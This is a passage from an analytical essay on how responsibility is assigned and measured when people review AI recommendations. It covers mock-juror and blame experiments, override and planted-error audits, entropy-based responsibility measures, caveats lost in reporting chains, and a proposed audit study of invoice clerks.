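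Liu and Li made a different comparison from Nyilasy and colleagues, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI partner in the same job, while Liu and Li kept the AI and gave it more of the work. Both sets of results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seemed free to decide. A loan officer seems freer than the AI beside them, but a reviewer who checks only procedure seems to have little freedom. Liu and Li also let participants rate both parties high or both low, which the slider used by Nyilasy and colleagues did not allow.

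A weak feeling of agency is compatible with either result, since people can accept responsibility for something that did not feel like their own act. The findings on felt responsibility may really conflict, though. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether a human or an AI had advised them. Nyilasy's participants took more responsibility themselves when they had an AI partner. The experiments differ in whether the AI was an adviser or a team member, and in whether participants acted or only imagined making a mistake, but neither can show whether those differences explain the results.

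### Whether feelings and judgements change behaviour

Accepting responsibility on a slider costs participants nothing, but Leib and colleagues ran an experiment in which punishing others cost money. They collected advice written by people and by AI, some of it encouraging selfishness and some generosity. Decision-makers read a piece of advice, or none, and then acted selfishly or generously. Other participants could give up some of their own money to punish the decision-makers.

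Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, evaluators punished selfish people less if they had been advised to be selfish and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, a result similar to the finding in the imaginary bank, but did not punish them more. If this carries over to a workplace, an employee who follows bad advice from software may be treated as leniently as one who follows bad advice from a person, even though colleagues consider the first employee more responsible.

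Feeling responsible may not make people intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports research on what influences drivers to retake control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating such a car. But their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong, and those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. The research measured drivers' intention to take over, and they may react differently on the road.

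The evidence is firmer that delegating a task can change how people behave. Leib and colleagues cite experiments by Köbis and others (2024) in which people could lie for money. People lied more when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they made it themselves. When they delegated, they lied more if they gave the AI a general goal or selected its training data than if they wrote explicit rules. The suggested reason is that vague instructions leave more room for excuses. For example, a manager who tells a system to "keep costs down" can deny wanting a particular refusal more easily than one who wrote the rule that produced it.

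### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

In medicine, other people's judgements can have direct legal consequences. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late.

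When AI was not mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had detected the bleed but the radiologist had not, nearly 75% did. Bernstein calls this a possible "AI penalty".

The penalty is partly reasonable, because ignoring a warning is worse than missing something nobody pointed out. But the jurors knew that this warning was correct. The radiologist would have seen it among many others, some of them false, and jurors never hear about the false alarms a doctor rightly dismissed. Participants were more lenient when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. Where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the scans the AI cleared were abnormal. Bernstein reports that knowing the error rates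 also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

A radiologist who expects the penalty has a reason to act on alerts that seem wrong. Suppose that every missed bleed leads to a trial, that jurors vote as they did in the study, and that losing costs the doctor 100 times as much as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. Without AI, the expected cost of not ordering a scan for a patient with a 1.5% chance of bleeding is 0.015 × 0.56 × 100 = 0.84. That is less than the expected cost of an unnecessary scan, 0.985, so the doctor does not order one. After an alert, the expected cost of not ordering a scan rises to 0.015 × 0.75 × 100, or about 1.13, so the doctor orders the scan.

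A good alert should also raise the doctor's estimate of the danger, and some extra scans would find bleeds. But in this example, the doctor has already taken the alert into account and still thinks the chance of a bleed is only 1.5%, so the decision changes solely because the doctor fears a jury. A hospital that later counts how often its radiologists accept alerts could mistake this caution for agreement.

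The same team tested a remedy with 282 participants. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, again describes a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI flagged correctly. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

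The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for doing a first reading without the AI. That credit is defensible because a first reading can produce an independent opinion. But it also takes time, and a hurried first reading might earn the same credit in court as a careful one. According to AJMC (2026), the experiment does not show whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

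### When the AI's advice departs from normal treatment

Lawyers had worried instead that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following unusual advice from an AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

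The story concerns a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dosage or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7. These are the American averages, arranged by the dosage that the patient received:

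| Dosage the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had advised the other dosage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In each row the doctor gave the same treatment and the patient came to harm. Agreement with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points in both rows, so the advice gave the doctor some protection, even for a nonstandard dosage. German physicians also rated the nonstandard dosage as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but German laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly in that case.

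Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, and that it gives them a strong incentive to accept advice that matches standard care. But the differences are modest, and every average is above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally think any of the decisions was unreasonable. Participants answered in 2023 and 2024, and opinions of medical AI may have changed since.

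### Nobody's job is at stake

None of these experiments put an employee's job at risk. A participant who accepts 59% of the blame for an imaginary loan loses nothing, but a loan officer who did so in front of an auditor might be dismissed. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only stated judgements in one kind of workplace. The finding that people take on extra responsibility when they work with an AI may therefore not hold in a disciplinary hearing, where they have much more reason to defend themselves.

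A target could also keep people from acting on the responsibility they feel. One of naviHealth's case managers might feel fully responsible for a patient and still not authorise another week of care, because the extra days would count against the case manager. No participant in the experiments had to make that choice. The overseers in the drone experiment were also novices who made only ten decisions each, whereas approval fatigue develops over hundreds of requests.

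The mock jurors read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, question each other's views and know that their verdict will affect two actual people. More importantly, the researchers studied jurors, not radiologists. The claim that doctors will defer to more alerts is a prediction based on their incentives, and testing it would require observing how they handle alerts over months.

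Records of real decisions, such as the overrides in Allegheny County, reflect caseloads, managers and careers, but they don't show how responsible the screeners felt. Feelings and ratings of responsibility also don't measure how much a person contributed to a decision. Some researchers have tried to calculate that contribution using entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

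## How to measure responsibility at a hand-off

Anyone who wants to calculate what a reviewer contributes needs a record of what the system recommended and what the person then did. Most organisations already have one in their logs, which yield four simple measures:

| Measure | Calculation | What a low figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Decisions that depart from the recommendation ÷ all decisions | Careless approval, or software that is rarely wrong |
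| Edit rate | Drafts the person changed before approving ÷ all drafts | Careless approval, or good drafts |
| Time before approval | Time between opening a case and deciding it | An unread file, or an easy case |
| Escalation rate | Cases passed to someone with more authority ÷ all cases | Few hard cases, or staff who have learned not to ask |

Very short review times are better evidence than long ones of whether the reviewer read the file. Someone who approves a ten-page file after four seconds has not read it, but a file that stays open for forty minutes may have been open while the reviewer was away. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 60 seconds could come from a reviewer who spends about a minute on every case, or from one who spends 5 seconds on each of nine cases and 555 on the tenth. The second pattern makes sense if the tenth case was the difficult one, so an analyst should compare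 the times with the difficulty of the cases.

### Why an override rate misleads

Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 cases and overrides the software in 20 of them, correctly each time. This 2% override rate could mean that the software made 20 errors and the reviewer caught them all, or that it made 100 and the reviewer approved the other 80. The log would be the same in both cases, because it records an approved error in the same way as an approved correct recommendation.

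A target override rate would not help. If the software made only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who had to override 5% would need to reverse at least 30 correct ones. A fall in the rate from 5% to 2% could also mean either that the software has improved or that the reviewer is tired.

One remedy is to have experts re-examine a random sample of the approved cases, as UnitedHealth could do with denials that patients never appealed. The experts must not know what the reviewer decided, and they must be better than the reviewer at spotting errors, or they will miss the same ones.

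### Planted errors

The organisation can also mix deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. A laboratory can test an AI grader in much the same way. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County created such a test by accident.

Suppose the organisation adds 50 planted errors to the 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches all 50 probably caught nearly all the real errors too. A reviewer who catches 10 has a catch rate of 20%, so the 20 correct overrides suggest about 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 real errors. This estimate is rough, because 10 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 11% to 33%, or between about 60 and 180 real errors. Even so, the test is easily enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches everything.

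The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Test designers can make planted errors realistic by copying past mistakes, but the organisation knows about those mistakes only because somebody found them, so the copies will tend to be too easy to notice. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may lead reviewers to look harder. If the software made 20 real errors, 50 planted ones raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to almost 7%.

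A planted error that reviewers miss could also stop a real payment or delay a patient's treatment, so the organisation has to block it before it takes effect, and the block may fail. Planted errors also take up time that reviewers could have spent on real cases. At ten minutes each, 50 planted errors take more than eight hours.

Secret tests can damage trust. Reviewers who discover them may feel that their managers are trying to trap them, and may later dismiss a strange but real case as another test. Managers can reduce this resentment by announcing that there will be tests and reporting results only for the whole team. But reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual, in which case the result measures what they can do rather than what they normally do.

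Planted errors work best on questions with a definite right answer, such as whether a bank account belongs to a supplier. It is harder to plant an error about whether an 85-year-old patient needs another week of nursing care, because competent doctors may disagree.

### Evidence that approval works

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose using evidence of this kind to sort the AI agents that banks deploy into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

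A bank can't claim T2 merely by configuring the software to request approval. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, the agent belongs in T3 whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for a T2 claim:

- approval latency, meaning the time reviewers take before approving
- the edit rate
- the rejection rate
- resource display, which identifies the file, account or system that the action will affect
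- consequence display, which describes what the action will do
- the quality of a sample of reviews.

They also plant errors, a method they call habituation testing. The planted proposals are materially incorrect but harmless, and the software intercepts them before they take effect.

The two items about displays cover what the reviewer could have known, which the first three measures leave out. Judging a reviewer fairly requires a copy of the screen they saw, because an engineer who approves "run repair script" after a minute's thought has had less chance to prevent a disaster than one who approves "delete the live billing database" after ten seconds.

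For T3, Hsu and colleagues would record whether the agent asks for help at the right time, what information it passes on, and what it does while it waits. They also separate the time a person takes to acknowledge the request from the time they take to gain competent control. The difference can be large. In OpenAI's training incident of September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours.

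The paper is a working draft and reports no results. It sets no threshold, in seconds or rejections, for telling real review from reflex. Its open questions include which log patterns indicate careful review and whether people's responses to planted errors predict their responses to unusual real cases. Hsu and colleagues also want labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff.

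Assurance can have three levels. At the lowest, the bank compiles its own documents and settings. At the next, it tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. Even that assessor would need the bank's approval logs, because only records of the agent's actual use can show whether staff considered its proposals or approved them by reflex.

### Douer and Meyer's measure

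A log can also show how far the final action depends on the recommendation. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this dependence into a measure of human responsibility. They used entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The formula for the entropy of an action *Z* is

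H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*),

where p(*z*) is the probability of each possible action. The conditional entropy H(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows *Y*:

H(*Z*|*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) Σ p(*z*|*y*) log₂ p(*z*|*y*).

Douer and Meyer define human responsibility for the output *Z* as

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ H(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the action the person and the machine carry out together, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the pieces of information the machine acquires, *Y*ₐ is the result of its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once all the machine's variables are known. It is 0 if those variables completely determine *Z* and 1 if *Z* is independent of them. Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties an operator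 is accountable for.

Where a machine only classifies each case and a person has the final word, the definition simplifies to H(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ H(*Z*), with *Y* as the recommendation. Suppose software recommends paying half of a company's invoices and withholding payment on the other half, and a reviewer overrides 2% of each kind. The final actions are also evenly split, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

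H(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14,

and the reviewer's responsibility is about 0.14. If the reviewer overrides 10% of each kind, it is about 0.47. The score is therefore not the share of decisions that the reviewer changed. It rises steeply at first because even a few overrides make the outcome much harder to predict from the recommendation.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. They assumed that the operator knows how good the machine is and uses its advice optimally. In their numerical example, the operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The results were the same whether the operator had to authorise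 each attack or could only abort it, although the model does not include the time available. They concluded that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because a rational operator will nearly always follow a machine that is much better than they are.

But they found an exception for operators who weigh mistakes very differently from the machine's designers, for example by treating harm to civilians as far worse. These operators will rely on the machine less. With a machine three times as good as the operator, a large difference of this kind raised the operator's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A person can therefore contribute different values even when the machine is more accurate.

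### Random overrides and careful agreement

The measure cannot distinguish good judgement from noise. Suppose software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, its recommendations are evenly split, and each reviewer below spreads any overrides evenly between the two kinds:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions that remain | H(*Z*\|*Y*) ÷ H(*Z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
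| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 180 | 0.47 |
| Overrides after reading the files | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.47 |

The random reviewer fixes 10 errors and creates 90, while the careful one fixes 80 and creates 20, yet both score 0.47. The model is built on the assumption that there is no noise inside the system, so all the unpredictability counts as the person's, including what comes from a careless click. The score can also be too low. If the software is right every time, a reviewer who studies all 1,000 files and agrees with it scores 0, the same as one who never opens them.

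*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predictions of a theoretical model of responsibility correlated strongly with the responsibility participants took on and with their own rankings of it. But participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were, so they took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model. A company that rewarded staff for high responsibility scores could encourage the same mistake.

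The analyst's choice of cases can also distort the ratio. A clerk who sees only the invoices that software has flagged always receives the same recommendation. Because the recommendation never varies, it gives no information about what the clerk will decide, so the ratio is 1 even if the clerk overrides just 2% of the flags. To avoid this, the analyst must include the invoices that the software let through. At the other extreme, a reviewer who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the software still completely determines the result.

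The calculation also assumes that the pattern of decisions is stable over time. If an engineer reviews well in January but has approval fatigue by June, one score for the whole period does not describe either month accurately. Douer and Meyer suggest that if behaviour changes, the calculation should be repeated at different times.

Their original measure gives an average over many decisions, but a court usually wants to know about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) developed three measures for past events, two of which concern a single interaction. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead compares the expected cost of decisions under the action someone took with the expected cost under an alternative. If all mistakes cost the same, this comparison would distinguish the random reviewer in the table, who raises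 the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 180, from the careful one, who reduces it to 40. But somebody has to put a cost on each kind of mistake, and a lender and a rejected applicant may choose very different figures.

### Caveats that disappear on the way up

All these measures compare a recommendation with a decision, so they miss what happened to the recommendation before it reached the person. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, proposes that decisions can go wrong through "qualification attrition", in which assumptions, uncertainty, dissent and other caveats weaken or disappear as people and AI systems pass an analysis along. In his example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. By the time it reaches the executive, it has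 become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

This can happen even when everyone in the chain is competent, because each summary may be reasonable for its purpose. Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that matter to a decision and those that the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. A longer report doesn't necessarily close the gap, because the caveat that matters may be harder to find there than in a one-page summary. An explainable AI system doesn't close it either if somebody later drops the caveat.

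Hill presents this as a theory and reports no test of it. He also accepts that people lost caveats long before AI, so researchers would need to compare chains that include AI with ordinary ones. The idea is testable because organisations keep successive versions of documents. A researcher could follow one caveat about the invoice software, as in this invented chain:

| Document | What it contains about small suppliers | Condition of the caveat |
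|---|---|---|
| Software maker's test report | 12 of 40 flags on small suppliers were wrong, too few cases for a firm estimate | Original |
| Analyst's memo | "Less reliable for small suppliers" | Weakened |
| Manager's slide | "Some limitations remain" | Weakened |
| Paper for the finance director | "95% accurate overall" | Removed |

The researcher would then ask the finance director which invoices the software handles badly. If the director answers "small suppliers", they may have heard about the problem outside the documents, for example in a meeting. If the director doesn't know, they approved the software without information that might have changed the decision.

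Tracing one caveat shows how it gets lost, but to estimate how often this happens, the researcher could trace 100 caveats from different decisions. If each step keeps 80% of the caveats that reach it, only about 51 survive three steps (0.8³), even though someone checking a single step would see little wrong. The researcher should choose the caveats before learning how the decisions turned out, to avoid the temptation to pick the one warning that later proved right and ignore fifty that did not matter.

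An experiment could test whether losing a caveat does any harm by giving two groups of managers the same analysis, one with the caveat and one without it. If both groups made the same decisions, the missing caveat would not explain a bad one. Researchers would also have to distinguish accidental loss from deliberate deletion. A reference to AI disappeared between the two versions of Amazon's outage paper that the *Financial Times* saw, but only the people involved could explain why.

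### What fieldwork finds

Two earlier field studies found things that a log of recommendations and decisions would leave out. In *Who Takes Responsibility for AI?*, Thuis, Li and van Heck (2023) studied a large organisation where AI had changed people's tasks and staff did not always understand the work they were expected to take responsibility for. In some cases people treated responsibility as shared, in others it centred on the data scientists, and in others on the business experts who knew the subject. Thuis and colleagues explain these three patterns by how tasks had moved and what explanations people needed and sought.

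These differences can matter even when the logs look the same. For example, two departments might each have a business expert who approves every AI forecast. In the first, the expert checks the forecast against experience and expects to defend it. In the second, the expert assumes the data scientists have checked it, while the data scientists assume the expert will notice anything odd. Both logs contain the expert's name and a click. An interviewer could discover the problem in a morning by asking each person what they think the others check.

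In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital that predicts which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses monitored the risk scores and phoned emergency department doctors about patients who might need treatment. This reversed the usual hierarchy, since nurses were now prompting doctors. The nurses had to work out how to raise a machine's warning with a busy doctor who hadn't asked for it. Elish and Watkins called this repair work because it mended the disruption the new technology had caused.

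When a nurse calls a doctor about an alert and the doctor listens because of how the nurse presents the case, the nurse contributes a great deal to the outcome without overriding anything. A log might record only the alert, the call and the order for treatment, and an analyst could conclude that the nurse merely relayed a message. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term "invisible compensatory labor" for the wider pattern, in which operators bridge communication gaps and resolve ambiguities to keep a workflow going. An organisation that sees only the log may cut this work to save money.

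For *Strategic Embedding of Responsible AI*, Tomminen, Leppäniemi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 44 senior professionals, including chief executives and AI directors, between February and December 2025. One vice president told them, "We always have human oversight into these matters." Others described rules about data and having one AI agent check another's email before it goes out. Tomminen and colleagues conclude that organisations build responsibility into the design of their work. Their interviews are good evidence of what managers intend and believe. But the researchers did not watch anyone review an output, and the vice president could be right about oversight even if reviewers have only eight seconds per case.

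Observation has its own weaknesses. People may work more carefully when a researcher is watching, and a few weeks in one office may not be typical. The researcher also needs the organisation's permission, and an organisation with something to hide can refuse.

### Inquiries and court disclosure

A court or public inquiry can often obtain evidence that an organisation would not give a researcher, such as emails, drafts, disciplinary records and testimony under oath. Such evidence is especially useful for finding people who shaped a hand-off without taking part in it. The log of a nursing-home case might contain the names of a case manager and a doctor, but not of the manager who lowered a target from 3% to 1%. The personnel records that a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show whether case managers received worse evaluations after approving extra days.

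An inquiry can also look at events long before the decision that went wrong. Measuring the operators' response times at Three Mile Island would not have shown that managers had known about the clogging for weeks.

Courts and inquiries usually act after something has gone wrong, so they see few ordinary cases and almost none in which a reviewer prevented a disaster. An investigator who reads only the files of people whom an organisation harmed can't calculate a catch rate. Because witnesses know what happened next, they may misremember whether they had doubts at the time. Many also have lawyers and want to protect their jobs. The process is slow, so logs may be gone before anyone asks for them.

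### A study of one hand-off

The methods are more useful in combination, because each can rule out explanations that the others leave open. Take the hand-off at which the invoice software passes a flagged invoice to a clerk, who either confirms the flag or releases the payment. A manager then signs off the clerk's decision. Suppose that ten clerks together receive 6,000 flags in twelve weeks. A study could work like this:

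1. Before it starts, an outside researcher, the company and the clerks' representatives agree which errors a competent clerk should detect and what result will count as nominal review. The company promises not to discipline anyone over the results.
2. The company logs every recommendation and decision, the time taken, the documents opened, the phone calls made and the cases escalated. It includes the invoices that the software did not flag, so that the researcher can calculate Douer and Meyer's ratio.
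3. Two experienced accountants decide a random sample of 300 real flags from scratch, without seeing the score or the clerk's decision. This gives an estimate of how often the software and the clerks are wrong.
4. The researcher plants 100 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, using copies of old invoices so that no supplier has to wait. The files look alike, except that each wrong flag comes with a genuine letter confirming the supplier's new bank account. The cases go all the way through the manager's sign-off, and the software stops them just before payment.
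5. An observer spends two weeks with the clerks and interviews them and their managers separately about targets, workarounds and what happens to people who disagree.
6. The researcher traces the software maker's main caveats through the training material to the clerks' screens, and asks the clerks which of them they know.

The planted correct flags are necessary because a clerk who releases 60% of invoices at random will release about 60 of the 100 wrongly flagged invoices, which looks like a fair catch rate, but will also release about 60 of the correctly flagged ones. The difference between the two figures matters because it shows whether the evidence in the file affects the decision.

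Suppose the agreed rule is that review is nominal if the evidence changes the final outcome in fewer than 10 cases out of 100. In the study, 4 of the 100 planted wrong flags and 3 of the 100 correct ones led to a release that the manager signed off. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +6 if the clerks differ little from one another. The whole interval is below 10, so the review is nominal for errors of this kind, however long the clerks had the files open. The review would be working if the figures were 70 and 5, and poor but not nominal if they were 25 and 5.

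A nominal result doesn't yet show that the clerks are to blame. To test whether they lack time, the company could halve the caseload of five clerks chosen at random and repeat the planted errors. If those clerks then catch far more of the errors than the others do, the caseload was a cause, and whoever set it shares responsibility for the errors that clerks miss.

The researcher should also count releases before and after the manager's sign-off. If the clerks released 65 of the 100 wrong flags and the manager reinstated 61 of them, the final count of releases would still be 4, even though the clerks had read the letters and acted on them. In that case, the next interview should be with the manager.
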